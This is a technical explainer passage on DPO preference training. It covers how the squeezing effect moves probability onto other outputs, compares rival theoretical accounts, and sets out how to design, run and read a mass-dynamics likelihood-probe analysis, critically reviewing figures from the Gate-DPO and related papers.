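Ren and Sutherland prove that output $k$ always loses probability and that the most likely of the other outputs always gains, whatever the step size. The effect on the rest depends on the distribution. If all outputs start equally likely, $T$ is zero and all outputs except $k$ gain equally, as Ren and Sutherland also found in a simulation with 50 classes. Language models rarely start from such a flat distribution, because in most positions only a few of the vocabulary's many thousands of tokens are plausible.

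### The low-probability valley

Ren and Sutherland call a region where the model's probabilities are already very low a "valley". The table shows that pushing down an output there lowers its probability far less than it lowers that of other outputs. The step on D removes 0.0008 of probability from D and 0.087 from B and C combined, about a hundred times as much. The step on B removes 0.116 from B and only 0.022 from C and D combined. C loses nearly half its probability in both cases, but only the step on B lowers its target's probability by much.

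Whether training raises or lowers an output, the force on its score is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the output's probability. The force on an output being raised therefore shrinks as the output approaches certainty, while the force on an output being lowered is greatest when it has almost no probability left.

DPO weights each pair by $\sigma(-\beta m)$, which shrinks as the pair's margin $m$ grows. But the margin measures change from the reference model, so a rejected response made up of tokens the reference model already gave very low probability starts with the same weight as any other. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that handle images and text, attributes squeezing to these "easy negatives". It argues that DPO's weighting still leaves too much of the gradient on the rejected response, even though the loss on such pairs may be small.

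The total log-probability of a response is a poor guide to whether the response lies in a valley, because squeezing happens at individual tokens. A long response can have a very low total without containing any unlikely tokens. A ten-token response in which one token has probability 0.0001 can have a much higher total and still cause squeezing at that token.

### How training on one example moves another

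The softmax step describes a single prediction. To describe how training on one example changes the prediction on another, Ren and Sutherland split the change into three factors. Let $x_u$ be the input in the update, $y_u$ its target and $x_o$ the input under observation. For a small step,

$$\Delta\log\pi(\cdot\mid x_o)\approx-\eta\,\mathcal{A}(x_o)\,\mathcal{K}(x_o,x_u)\,\mathcal{G}(x_u,y_u)$$

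where $\eta$ is now the plain learning rate. Reading from the right, $\mathcal{G}$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the scores. In ordinary supervised training it is the difference between the predicted probabilities and the target, so it fixes the direction and strength of the push. $\mathcal{K}$, the empirical neural tangent kernel, consists of inner products between the gradients of the scores at the two inputs. It determines how much of the push carries over from $x_u$ to $x_o$. $\mathcal{A}$ depends only on the current probabilities at $x_o$ and turns changes in scores into changes in log-probability. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, compares this to the analysis of forces in physics: the force comes from the prediction gap $\mathcal{G}$, and the similarity term $\mathcal{K}$ and the normalisation term $\mathcal{A}$ shape its effect.

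Ren and Sutherland illustrate the formula with a small network that classifies handwritten digits. Training on an image of a 4 also raises the probability of the label "4" for images of a 9, because the two digits look alike and $\mathcal{K}$ between them is large. Predictions for images that look nothing like a 4 hardly change.

In a language model, the input at each position is the prompt plus the response so far, and the formula sums over all positions in the training response. DPO has two such sums, one that pushes the chosen response up and one that pushes the rejected response down. Each sum also pushes similar text in the same direction. The softmax step is the special case in which the features stay fixed and the two inputs are the same. $\mathcal{K}$ is then a multiple of the identity matrix, and the formula reduces to $\eta\,(p_i-T)$ once $\eta$ again includes the squared feature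 length.

Ren and Sutherland attribute most of the widespread probability loss under DPO to squeezing, because similarity to the rejected response does not fully explain it. If the downward push spread only through similarity, unrelated text should have lost little probability.

### Why late off-policy DPO falls into the valley

Off-policy preference data come from people or other models, so both responses in a pair may contain wording that the model in training would seldom use. SFT on the chosen responses then sharpens the model's predictions, and every epoch of DPO further lowers the probability of the same rejected responses. After several passes over a fixed dataset, a response that was only unusual at the start can become extremely unlikely. On-policy responses are sampled from the model itself, so their tokens are usually likely, and fresh sampling replaces rejected responses before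 training has pushed their probability far down.

If this account is right, longer SFT should make the squeezing worse, because it leaves the model's output distribution more peaked. Ren and Sutherland ran DPO after zero, one and ten epochs of SFT, and the tracked responses did lose probability faster after longer SFT.

They also looked for the output that gained probability. At each position of the chosen response, they took the most likely next token, given the prompt and the preceding tokens of the chosen response, and added up the log-probabilities of these top tokens. Over eight epochs of DPO, the sum rose from −113 to −63. By comparison, the log-probability of the chosen response had risen from −130 to −90 during SFT.

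This is good evidence that the next-token predictions sharpened along the chosen response, but it does not show which complete response, if any, absorbed the missing probability. Each top token is predicted from the chosen response's preceding words, not from the earlier top tokens, so the top tokens may not form a sentence when joined. A sum of −63 also still corresponds to a probability of about $4\times10^{-28}$. Ren and Sutherland suggest that such sharpening could explain why some models repeat phrases after preference training, but it can equally well raise the probability of a good token.

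A more direct test was to move the rejected responses out of the valley before DPO began. Ren and Sutherland added a second version of SFT that trained on both the chosen and the rejected responses, and then ran the usual DPO. With the extended SFT, other responses lost probability more slowly and the top-token sum rose more slowly. Two language models then judged answers from the extended pipeline against answers from the standard one:

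| Epochs of DPO | Win rate, ChatGPT as judge | Win rate, Claude 3 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47% | 47% |
| 2 | 65% | 52% |
| 4 | 69% | 60% |
| 6 | 67% | 54% |

The extended pipeline starts out slightly worse than the standard one, as expected after training on rejected answers, but overtakes it during DPO. The judges disagree about the size of the benefit. Smaller gradients could also explain the result. More likely tokens tend to have smaller gradients, and under the entanglement equations of Yuan and colleagues, a smaller rejected gradient has less effect on the chosen response even without squeezing. So the test supports raising the probability of rejected responses before DPO, but it doesn't show that squeezing is the only reason this helps.

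### Where the one-step picture stops

The derivation leaves out the chosen response, and including it reverses the result at some positions. When the two tokens in a pair follow the same context, the upward push changes each score by $-\eta p_i$, plus an extra $\eta$ for the chosen token. The downward push changes each score by $+\eta p_i$, minus an extra $\eta$ for the rejected token. The $p_i$ terms cancel, so only the scores of the two tokens in the pair change.

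Suppose B is the chosen output in the example and D the rejected one. After a step of size 1, the probabilities are 0.636 for A, 0.324 for B, 0.039 for C and 0.0003 for D. A and C each lose 20% of their probability, which goes to B. No probability is squeezed into A, even though it is the most likely output.

Ren and Sutherland acknowledge this cancellation, which they credit to Razin and colleagues, but argue that squeezing still dominates when the contexts differ. The two responses in a pair have the same context at every token up to and including the first one that differs. After that token, the downward push acts in contexts that occur only along the rejected response. How far the upward push still offsets it depends on $\mathcal{K}$, an interaction Ren and Sutherland leave to future work.

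The guarantee that the most likely output gains probability applies only to the context of the update. For example, suppose $\mathcal{K}$ between two contexts is a positive multiple of the identity matrix. A downward push in the first context then raises, in the second, the scores of the tokens that were likely in the first. These may be common words that are likely in both contexts, or they may be quite wrong for the second.

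In a deep network, $\mathcal{K}$ is also not a multiple of the identity, because training changes the features as well as the final layer, and a push on one token's score can move the scores of related tokens. The account of a whole run further assumes that one example's relative influence on others stays fairly stable, which Ren and Sutherland checked on digits and on language models. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) applies the same decomposition to models that refuse harmless requests, but only to the first token of each response, to keep the analysis manageable. For DPO, that restriction would leave only the first position, where the two pushes share a context.

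### The most likely output or the best-aligned one?

*Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs* (Jian, Yang and colleagues, 2025) states a theorem about where probability goes in one DPO step on complete responses. If the chosen response becomes less likely, the rejected response does not become more likely, and probability flows mainly to $y^*$, the most likely output outside the pair. If the rejected response becomes less likely, probability flows to the chosen response or to $y^*$, depending on their initial probabilities and on gradient similarity.

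Their starting point is an equation that holds for any output $y$ when the step is small:

$$\Delta\pi(y\mid x)\approx C\,\pi(y\mid x)\,\langle g_y,\;g_w-g_l\rangle$$

Here $g_y$ is the gradient of the output's log-probability, and the other symbols are defined as in the entanglement equations. The output's current probability scales the change, and the inner product determines its sign. A very likely output can therefore lose a lot of probability if its gradient is similar to that of the rejected response.

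Jian and colleagues prove the first part of the theorem by assuming that every output other than $y_w$, $y_l$ and $y^*$ has almost no probability and a gradient unlike those of $y_w$ and $y_l$. Only three outputs then matter, so if two of them lose probability, the third must gain it. They justify the assumption by treating $y_w$ and $y_l$ as the most probable outputs, which is seldom true of off-policy data. For long responses, no three outputs are likely to hold nearly all the probability.

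The proof of the second part has a more serious problem. In the equation for $y^*$, it replaces $\langle g_{y^*},g_w\rangle$ with $\lVert g_{y^*}\rVert^2$, which contradicts the general equation and makes it look as if training were pushing $y^*$ up directly.

A supporting corollary, that the chosen response's probability always changes at least as favourably as the rejected one's, also fails when the two gradients point in similar directions. For example, if a chosen response with probability 0.5 falls by 0.06 in log-probability and a rejected one with probability 0.001 falls by 0.24, the chosen response loses about 0.03 of probability and the rejected one about 0.0002. The corollary does hold for log-probabilities, which is enough to show that the rejected response's probability falls whenever the chosen one's does.

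Their experiment used one prompt, "11 × 12 = ?", and Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small open model. From 500 sampled answers, they took the five most likely correct ones as chosen responses and five incorrect ones as rejected responses. They left the model's most likely answer out of both sets. During DPO, the chosen answers and the most likely answer gained probability, while the rejected ones lost it. This result is consistent with the theorem, but it would also be consistent with the general equation if the most likely answer's gradient were closer to the chosen answers' gradients than to the rejected ones'.

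Razin and colleagues make a different prediction about which outputs gain. Their theorem on single tokens ranks the tokens outside the pair by alignment with the direction from rejected to chosen, $\langle u_z,u_w-u_l\rangle$, whereas the squeezing formula ranks them by current probability. Both analyses explain how probability can leave the pair, and Ren and Sutherland regard them as in good agreement, but the predictions differ when the most likely output resembles the rejected one.

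The one-coordinate example from the previous section shows the disagreement. "Yes" is at +1, "No" at −1 and "Never" at −2. Suppose the model says "No" 80% of the time and each of the others 10%, and training favours "Yes" over "Never". Moving the hidden embedding one unit in the favoured direction changes the three scores by +1, −1 and −2. The probability-weighted average change is −0.9, so "Yes" is above average and gains probability, while "No" and "Never" are below it and lose probability. Under squeezing, "No" would gain because it is the most likely output left after the push on "Never". Under the proof of Jian and colleagues, "No" would also gain, because it is more likely than "Yes".

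This matters when developers use preference pairs to remove a habit, because the rejected responses show the habit and the model's most likely output often does too. Training could strengthen the habit if squeezing dominates, but should weaken it if alignment between the vectors dominates.

The two accounts can be partly reconciled by working out what the downward push does on its own when the hidden embedding moves and the output vectors stay fixed. The score of each token $z$ then changes in proportion to

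$$\Big\langle u_z,\;\sum_j p_j u_j-u_l\Big\rangle$$

If all output vectors have the same length and are orthogonal, this is proportional to $p_z$ for every token except the rejected one, as in the squeezing formula. With real output vectors, it depends on both probability and similarity. Adding the upward push in the same context cancels the average over $p_j$ and leaves $\langle u_z,u_w-u_l\rangle$, the formula of Razin and colleagues. Their ranking therefore fits positions where the pair shares a context, and squeezing can have a larger effect after the responses diverge.

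The one-token runs of Razin and colleagues fit this division. The chosen token was typically the most likely one at the start, so squeezing would have raised its probability, but it fell.

### The two pushes over a training run

In *What Is Preference Optimization Doing, How and Why?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how the upward and downward pushes each affect the trained model's answers. They trained Pythia-2.8B with DPO and had it answer a separate set of prompts with greedy decoding. Then, at each saved checkpoint, they took the inner product between the gradient of one part of the DPO loss and the gradient of the negative log-likelihood of those answers. If it is positive, a step that reduces that part of the loss makes the answers more likely.

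Early in the run, the upward push on chosen responses raised the probability of the final answers, and the downward push on rejected responses lowered it. From around step 3,500 the downward push raised it instead, and after about step 5,500 the upward push lowered it. The two gradients stayed within the same order of magnitude throughout, so the reversal did not come from one growing much larger than the other.

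Wang and colleagues propose that the upward push eventually overfits to the chosen responses, while the downward push amplifies other outputs that are already likely. This amplification is the squeezing effect, which they adopt from earlier work as an assumption. The timing fits, since rejected responses should have very low probability by then. But the measurement does not show whether the final answers were already the most likely ones when the downward push began to favour them. Choosing the answers from the end of the run also makes late updates more likely to appear to lead towards them.

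Removing the push that worked against the final answers did not help. Wang and colleagues dropped the downward push for the first 3,000 steps in one run, and continued another from step 6,000 without the upward push. Such removals lowered win rates, destabilised training or both. Schedules that emphasised the upward push early and the downward push later worked better, and many improved on standard DPO. But in two of the three schedules Wang and colleagues illustrate, performance dropped notably late in training, when the downward push dominated. They conclude that the upward push is still needed at that stage to keep the model from collapsing.

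## How is a mass-dynamics analysis carried out and read?

Ren and Sutherland repeatedly scored a fixed set of responses during training, which let them see unrelated text losing probability. Mouiche and Bahi adapted this method and call it mass-dynamics analysis. It compares the log-probabilities that the reference model and the trained model assign to the same probe responses, which are never used as training targets.

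### The protocol

1. Set aside preference pairs that the training run will not use. Ren and Sutherland drew their main 500 prompts from the 5,000 training examples and built a second set from test prompts for comparison.
2. For each prompt, take the chosen and the rejected response and produce variants of both.
3. Add text that does not answer the prompt, such as answers to other prompts and scrambled words.
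4. Feed each response to the model after its prompt and add up the log-probabilities that the model gives to the response's actual tokens. This is called teacher forcing, because the model always continues from the given text and not from its own.
5. Do this with the reference model and with the trained model, subtract, and average the differences within each group of probes.

Ren and Sutherland scored their probes every 25 updates (100 training examples), which gives a curve for each type of response. The curves are worth the extra computation because a chosen response can gain probability early in a run and lose it later.

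Their full set has 14 types of response. These are the main ones, with examples from a conversation about getting rid of cigarette odour:

| Probe | Source | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen response | preference data | "You mentioned something about a cigarette smell, can you tell me what happened?" |
| Rejected response | preference data | an offer of more help if the user describes the situation |
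| Rephrasing that keeps the meaning | ChatGPT, told to change as many words as possible | a request for more details about the odour |
| Rephrasing that keeps the format | ChatGPT, told to change the meaning as much as possible | a question about an odour noticed earlier |
| Initial response | the model before fine-tuning | a guess that burning tobacco causes the smell |
| Answer to another question | chosen response for a different prompt | a remark about next month's game releases |
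| Random sentence | ChatGPT, told to match the chosen response's length | "The purple cat danced under the starry night sky with joyful abandon." |
| Scrambled text | words of the chosen response or of a random sentence, shuffled | "me about mentioned can smell, tell happened?" |

Mouiche and Bahi sort such probes into preferred variants, rejected variants and unrelated text. Some of the preferred variants are doubtful. Nobody has judged the model's initial response to be good, and the format-keeping rephrasing can be a poor answer if ChatGPT followed the instruction to change the meaning. One of their sample rephrasings begins with "@@@ Original Sentence:", apparently a leftover from the generation prompt. Reading a sample of the probes before scoring would help catch such problems.

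Ren and Sutherland found that their models treated all ChatGPT-written responses as very similar, even when their meanings differed greatly. A shift in rephrasings written by ChatGPT may therefore reflect its style more than the content of the chosen response. Having a second model or a person write some of the rephrasings would help to separate the two.

### The formulas

With $h_\theta(y)$ again standing for a response's log-ratio to the reference model, Mouiche and Bahi report three quantities:

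$$\Delta\text{Chosen}=\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{Y}_{\text{chosen}}}[h_\theta(y)],\qquad \Delta\text{Others}=\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{Y}_{\text{other}}}[h_\theta(y)]$$
$$\Delta\text{Margin}=\mathbb{E}\,[h_\theta(y_w)-h_\theta(y_l)]$$

where $\mathcal{Y}_{\text{chosen}}$ and $\mathcal{Y}_{\text{other}}$ are the preferred variants and the unrelated text. The last quantity is the average preference margin on the evaluation pairs, without the factor $\beta$.

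On the same set of pairs, the change in margin must equal the change for chosen responses minus the change for rejected ones, so the reported figures can be checked against each other. For standard DPO on Pythia-410M, Mouiche and Bahi report −11.90 for chosen responses and −26.35 for rejected ones. The difference, 14.45, equals the margin they report. For 14 of the 15 methods they compare, the figures agree to within 0.01. The exception is DPO after extended SFT, where the difference is 11.06 but the reported margin is 8.86, so at least one of the three figures must be wrong or come from different responses. The close agreement for the other methods also suggests that the reported chosen figure covers only the original chosen responses, although the formula averages over all preferred variants.

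Neither the chosen nor the unrelated probes include the outputs that gain probability under the squeezing effect. Ren and Sutherland look for these by tracking the top tokens along the chosen response, whose log-probabilities add up to the argmax sum:

$$A_\theta=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\max_{v}\,\log\pi_\theta(v\mid x,\,y_{w,<t})$$

Here $v$ ranges over the vocabulary. The sum is at least the log-probability of the chosen response. The two are equal only if every chosen token is the most probable token at its position, in which case greedy decoding would reproduce the chosen response.

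A rising $A_\theta$ can mean that the original top tokens became more likely, as the squeezing effect predicts, or that other tokens overtook them. Recording the top tokens before training and scoring the same tokens afterwards would separate the two cases. Computing the sum along the rejected response would also make sense, because the downward push acts in that response's contexts after it diverges from the chosen response.

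### Reading a change in log units

For standard DPO on Pythia-410M, Mouiche and Bahi report a change of −27.55 on unrelated text. As $e^{27.55}$ is about $9\times10^{11}$, a response with this change has become nearly a trillion times less likely. That sounds like a catastrophe, but it is a product over all the tokens in the response, and its meaning depends on how many there are:

| Tokens in the response | Change per token | Average effect on each token |
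|---|---|---|
| 20 | −1.38 | 75% less likely |
| 100 | −0.28 | 24% less likely |
| 300 | −0.09 | 9% less likely |

Over 20 tokens, the model's predictions have changed drastically, while over 300 the change would be hard to notice at any one position. These averages describe each position accurately only if the fall is spread evenly. In practice, a few tokens may account for most of it, and the largest single-token drops show whether they do.

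### Summed and per-token scores

Dividing each response's log-ratio by its number of tokens makes probes of different lengths easier to compare. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* uses the average log-probability per token as its measure of a model's confidence. *Limite 1B* (2026), the technical report on a language model, builds the same averaging into the DPO loss:

$$r_\theta(x,y)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})}$$

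Its reason is that a summed margin grows with the number of tokens, so the reward gap for a pair with unequal lengths partly reflects length.

The summed and per-token margins can move in opposite directions. Suppose a chosen response of 200 tokens falls by 20 log units and a rejected response of 40 tokens falls by 12. The summed margin falls by 8, so the rejected response has gained on the chosen one. Per token, the chosen response has lost 0.10 and the rejected one 0.30, so the margin rises by 0.20. Both results are correct because the two scores measure different things. The summed score describes the probability of the complete response, which is also what standard DPO trains on. The per-token score describes how well the model predicts a typical token of the text.

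Length still affects the average log-probability per token. *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection* (2026) sorted the tokens of model responses into 20 bins by position and found that the average log-probability rose steadily from the start of a response to its end. Longer responses contain more of these predictable late tokens, so they get higher per-token scores. Subtracting the reference model's score removes the part of this pattern that the trained and reference models share. But the log-probability of an almost certain token has little room to rise, so the change from the reference model may also depend on position. Plotting that change against position would show whether it does.

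The average per-token change also depends on how it is calculated. If a 20-token probe falls by 10 and a 200-token probe by 20, the mean of the two per-token changes is −0.30, but the total change divided by the total token count is −0.14. A report should therefore name the averaging rule and give the summed change, the per-token change and the token counts for each group.

### Likelihood shift and mass moved

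The name "mass dynamics" suggests that the analysis measures how much probability moved from one place to another. It measures relative changes in the likelihood of selected responses, which is a different quantity. The probability that a response gains or loses is

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\big(e^{h_\theta(y)}-1\big)$$

so it depends on the starting probability as well as on the log-ratio. In the experiments of Ren and Sutherland, scrambled text started at a log-probability of about −370 on Anthropic-HH, a dataset of conversations with an assistant. This corresponds to a probability of roughly $10^{-161}$, and the response cannot give up more than that however far it falls. By comparison, an answer with a probability of 0.01 gives up about 0.001 when its log-probability drops by just 0.1.

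Ordinary answers also have tiny probabilities. A chosen response with a log-probability of −130 has a probability of about $10^{-57}$, so all the probes for a prompt together account for almost none of the model's distribution. If every probe became a trillion times less likely, the rest of the distribution would have to grow only by an immeasurably small fraction to keep the total at one. A fall in all the probes therefore does not by itself show that much probability has moved or that any particular output has absorbed it.

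Mouiche and Bahi write that standard DPO suppressed "the remainder of the distribution" by 24.76 log units. This figure makes sense only as an average over the probes, because if the log-probability of every output but one had fallen by that much, the model would give practically the same response to a prompt every time.

A substantial amount of probability can move at a single token. If a word has a probability of 0.3 in some context and becomes 24% less likely, about 0.07 of the probability at that position goes to other words. Whether this matters depends on how often the model reaches such a context. The model almost never writes the first ten words of a scrambled sentence, so its predictions for the eleventh have little direct effect on users. Finding where most of the model's probability lies requires sampling from it.

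A likelihood shift on probes shows that training on some text has changed the model's predictions on other text, and it can show this long before the change is large enough to appear in samples. It is best to treat the shift as a sign of side effects whose practical importance needs a separate test.

### Is a change near zero the healthiest result?

For unrelated text, Mouiche and Bahi count changes closer to zero as healthier. This rule is reasonable for flagging large falls, but zero is a poor target because an untrained copy of the reference model would score exactly zero. So would a model in which answers to other questions rose by 10 log units and an equal number of scrambled texts fell by 10.

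The rule also treats the reference model's probabilities as ideal. A good assistant should be unlikely to answer a question about cigarette smoke with a recipe, but the reference model may not have fully learned this. Ren and Sutherland found that during SFT, the model became steadily more likely to answer one training question with the answer to another, which they suggest is one cause of hallucination. If preference optimisation later reverses that rise, ΔOthers becomes more negative even though the model has improved.

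Each kind of probe therefore needs its own reading:

| Probe | A fall may mean | A rise may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen response and rephrasings with the same meaning | displacement, harmful or benign | the model favours this kind of answer |
| Rejected response | the intended effect, or a push deep into a valley | the update on the chosen response carried over |
| Answer to another question | better focus on the prompt, or worse prediction of ordinary English | the model confuses answers from its training data |
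| Random English sentence | better focus on the prompt, or worse prediction of ordinary English | weaker dependence on the prompt |
| Scrambled text | better knowledge of word order, or general sharpening | worse knowledge of word order, or flatter predictions |

A single average over unrelated text hides these differences, and the longest or least likely probes can dominate it. In Ren and Sutherland's experiments on UltraFeedback, a dataset with longer responses, scrambled text started at a log-probability near −1,200, while the random sentences stayed between about −130 and −190. If each log-probability fell by 5% of its starting value, scrambled text would fall by about 60 log units and the random sentences by less than 10. An average over both would mostly reflect the scrambled text, the group whose fall matters least.

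### Controls

Supervised training on good answers can also make unrelated text less likely. In Ren and Sutherland's experiments, scrambled text lost probability throughout SFT, even though the loss included no rejected responses. A DPO run therefore needs a comparison run that starts from the same checkpoint and continues SFT on the chosen responses for the same number of updates at the same learning rate. The difference between the two runs estimates the effect of the preference loss better than the DPO run's change from the reference does.

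Held-out prompts are necessary because training directly pushes up the probability of chosen responses in the training set. Ren and Sutherland compared two probe sets during SFT and found that this push was generally stronger on the set drawn from the training prompts. An answer to another training question should not count as neutral unrelated text, because it is itself a training target, even though the model never sees it paired with the probe's prompt.

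Repeated runs with different random seeds show how much of a result is due to chance. For standard DPO on Pythia-410M, Mouiche and Bahi report a change in chosen responses of −11.90 log units in their main comparison, but −4.84 in a sensitivity test that they say used the same training budget. Their sequence-level gate, which weakens the push on very unlikely rejected responses, gives +1.17 in one and +3.50 in the other. The gate does better than standard DPO both times. But the two DPO baselines, which should be nearly the same, differ by seven log units, while several methods in the main comparison differ by less than one, which is too little to rank them with only one run per method.

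The mean should be reported with quantiles for each group to show the spread. A mean change of −27.5 could come from 100 probes that all fell by about that much, or from 90 that fell by 5 and 10 that fell by 230. The first pattern points to a broad change in the model's predictions, and the second to a few unusual texts.

Variants of the same prompt tend to move together, so uncertainty estimates should treat the prompt as the unit. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) tests whether preference optimisation moves models away from the way people write. It averages per-token preference margins within each prompt before averaging across prompts. For changes in the distance between model-written and human responses, it also reports intervals from 5,000 bootstrap draws, each of which recomputes the result on randomly resampled data. Resampling whole prompts would give such intervals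 for likelihood shifts. Measuring variation between training runs would still require repeated training, because all the draws would come from the same trained model.

The last control is ordinary text in its natural context. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* scores held-out human replies after the prompts that people wrote them for. Adding this control to a mass-dynamics analysis would show why answers to other questions become less likely. Suppose a recipe's log-probability falls by 20 after the question about cigarette smoke. If it also falls by 18 after a request for a recipe, the model has become worse at predicting recipes in general, and at most a small part of the first fall comes from the model staying on topic better. If it stays the same after the request for a recipe, the model has mainly learned not to give recipes to people who ask about smoke.

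The analysis works best when the preference data stay fixed. In on-policy DPO the training responses keep changing, and Ren and Sutherland note that this makes a set of probes collected in advance hard to use. The original chosen and rejected responses may soon look nothing like the text in the current updates. Adding new probes from each round of sampling would keep the analysis relevant, but the old ones would need to stay in the set for the curves to remain comparable.

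## What have mass-dynamics analyses found?

Mouiche and Bahi report the most detailed figures. They used mass-dynamics analysis to test Gate-DPO, their own variant of DPO, training four models (Pythia-410M, Qwen-0.5B, LLaMA-7B and Qwen1.5-7B) on two preference datasets, Anthropic-HH and UltraFeedback. Every run started from an SFT checkpoint and lasted five or six epochs, with a batch size of 4, a learning rate of $5\times10^{-7}$ and a $\beta$ of 0.1. The main runs on Pythia-410M used 5,001 preference pairs, or about 6,250 updates over five epochs.

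### Seven methods on one small model

Gate-DPO weakens the downward push on rejected responses that are already unlikely. It multiplies the rejected response's log-ratio by a gate $g$ between 0 and 1:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h_\theta(y_w)-g\,h_\theta(y_l)\,]\big),\qquad g=\sigma\big(50\,(s-0.10)\big)$$

Here $s$ is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model currently gives the rejected response's tokens. The gate is 0.99 when $s$ is 0.20, 0.5 when $s$ is 0.10 and 0.08 when $s$ is 0.05. A token-level version uses the tenth percentile of the token probabilities instead of the mean, with a threshold of 0.005. Its gate never falls below 0.44. Gating also slows the growth of the margin inside the loss, so a pair keeps more of its gradient weight and training continues to raise the chosen response's probability for longer.

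The comparison includes several older remedies. DPO-Shift scales down the rejected term by the same factor for all pairs, on a schedule. IPO replaces the logistic loss with a squared one that aims for a fixed margin. Cal-DPO adds terms that pull the chosen log-ratio towards +5 and the rejected one towards −5. Extended SFT trains on the rejected responses as well as the chosen ones before DPO begins. These are the average changes in log units on Pythia-410M, trained on Anthropic-HH:

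| Method | Margin | Chosen | Rejected | Unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +14.45 | −11.90 | −26.35 | −27.55 |
| DPO-Shift | +14.81 | −10.60 | −25.40 | −25.07 |
| DPO after extended SFT | +8.86 | −12.20 | −23.26 | −20.27 |
| IPO | +8.48 | −0.95 | −9.43 | −7.82 |
| Cal-DPO | +7.77 | +1.03 | −6.74 | −3.02 |
| Gate-DPO, sequence-level | +8.48 | +1.17 | −7.31 | −1.42 |
| Gate-DPO, token-level | +8.90 | +1.30 | −7.60 | −3.86 |

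Choosing the method with the largest margin would mean choosing DPO-Shift, which made the chosen responses about 40,000 times less likely and reduced the probability of unrelated text by an even larger factor. IPO and sequence-level Gate-DPO both reached a margin of 8.48, but the chosen responses became less likely under IPO and more likely under Gate-DPO. The log-probability of unrelated text also fell more than five times as far under IPO as under Gate-DPO.

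IPO's average margin of 8.48 is odd, though, because at $\beta=0.1$ its squared loss is smallest at a margin of 5 and pushes larger margins back down. Either the run overshot that target on the evaluation pairs or it used a different setting. A run that stopped nearer to 5 might have suppressed less.

Gate-DPO's lead over Cal-DPO is small: 0.14 log units on chosen responses and 1.6 on unrelated text. The table shows a clearer contrast between the first three methods, which lowered rejected responses by more than 20 log units, and the last four, which lowered them by less than 10. Mouiche and Bahi also combined the gate with the other remedies, for 15 methods in all. Across these, the change in rejected responses correlates with the change in unrelated text at 0.99. In this experiment, a developer could therefore have spotted the worst runs from the fall in `rewards/rejected`, which standard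 training logs already record. The match is less exact among the milder methods. Cal-DPO lowered rejected responses less than sequence-level Gate-DPO did, but lowered unrelated text more.

Which version of the gate does better also depends on the measurement. Mouiche and Bahi prefer the token-level version because it raised the likelihood of the chosen responses slightly more. But when they added the gate to DPO, IPO, Cal-DPO or DPO-Shift, the token-level version lowered the likelihood of unrelated text about twice as much as the sequence-level version, or more.

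The table lacks a checkpoint of standard DPO at a margin of 8.48, which it must have passed on its way to 14.45. That checkpoint would show how much damage DPO had done by then. Without it, it is unclear how much, if any, of Gate-DPO's advantage over DPO comes simply from ending training at a smaller margin. Early stopping could hardly explain the whole difference if DPO's chosen responses were already losing probability at 8.48, but the published averages do not show whether they were.

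### Differences between models

DPO's effect on chosen responses varies across models and datasets. On Anthropic-HH, standard DPO lowered their log-probability by 11.90 in Pythia-410M and 6.24 in Qwen1.5-7B, but by only 0.06 in LLaMA-7B. On UltraFeedback, it fell by 7.33 in Pythia-410M and rose by 1.13 in LLaMA-7B. Mouiche and Bahi conclude that scale alone does not determine squeezing, since Qwen1.5-7B and LLaMA-7B are about the same size but behaved so differently on Anthropic-HH.

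These figures do not take into account how far each run got. The difference between the chosen and rejected changes gives the margin that each model reached on Anthropic-HH:

| Model | Chosen | Rejected | Margin | Chosen change per log unit of margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | −11.90 | −26.35 | 14.45 | −0.82 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | −6.24 | −10.45 | 4.21 | −1.48 |
| LLaMA-7B | −0.06 | −0.88 | 0.82 | −0.07 |

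LLaMA-7B had barely begun to learn the preferences. At a margin of 0.82, the loss on a pair is still about 0.65, compared with 0.693 at the start. In the part of the run that Mouiche and Bahi plot, its average gradient weight on held-out pairs fell by 3.7%, while Pythia-410M's fell by 43.5%. So the small change in LLaMA-7B's chosen responses may mean that the model resists displacement, or only that training hardly changed it.

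Its UltraFeedback run has the same problem. The gradient weight fell by 5.0%, which corresponds to a margin of about one log unit. A chosen response that has gained a little probability this early may still lose it later. Jian and colleagues recorded this pattern in Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, where the log-probability of the chosen responses rose slowly and then declined, while that of the rejected responses fell throughout. The gradient term that governs the chosen response's probability changed from positive to negative, as the entanglement equations require.

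Qwen1.5-7B looks worse after adjusting for the margin. It lost 1.48 log units on the chosen responses for every log unit of margin, nearly twice as much as Pythia-410M, although its total drop was smaller. Displacement does not necessarily grow in proportion to the margin, so these ratios cannot replace a comparison at equal margins. But they show that a small total change in a lightly trained model is weak evidence of safety.

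With the default thresholds, Gate-DPO raised the chosen responses in all eight combinations of model and dataset. The largest change was in Pythia-410M on UltraFeedback, from −7.33 under DPO to +11.82. Rejected responses also fell less with the gate in 38 of 40 comparisons, which covered five base methods, four models and both versions of the gate. The two exceptions were LLaMA-7B after extended SFT, where the rejected responses had not fallen in the first place. In one of these runs, the token-level gate raised them by 2.17 log units. The likely reason is entanglement. Once the gate weakens the downward push on a rejected response, the upward push on a similar chosen response can raise the rejected one too.

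There is much less evidence about unrelated text. Mouiche and Bahi report how it changes only for Pythia-410M on Anthropic-HH, so their evidence that a large margin can hide the suppression of unrelated text comes from a single model with 410 million parameters.

### How far the figures can be trusted

The Gate-DPO paper is a preprint that reports no training seeds, repeated training runs or error bars, so each entry in its main table has to be treated as a single run. Its two DPO baselines, −11.90 in the main comparison and −4.84 in the sensitivity tests, show how much results could vary between runs.

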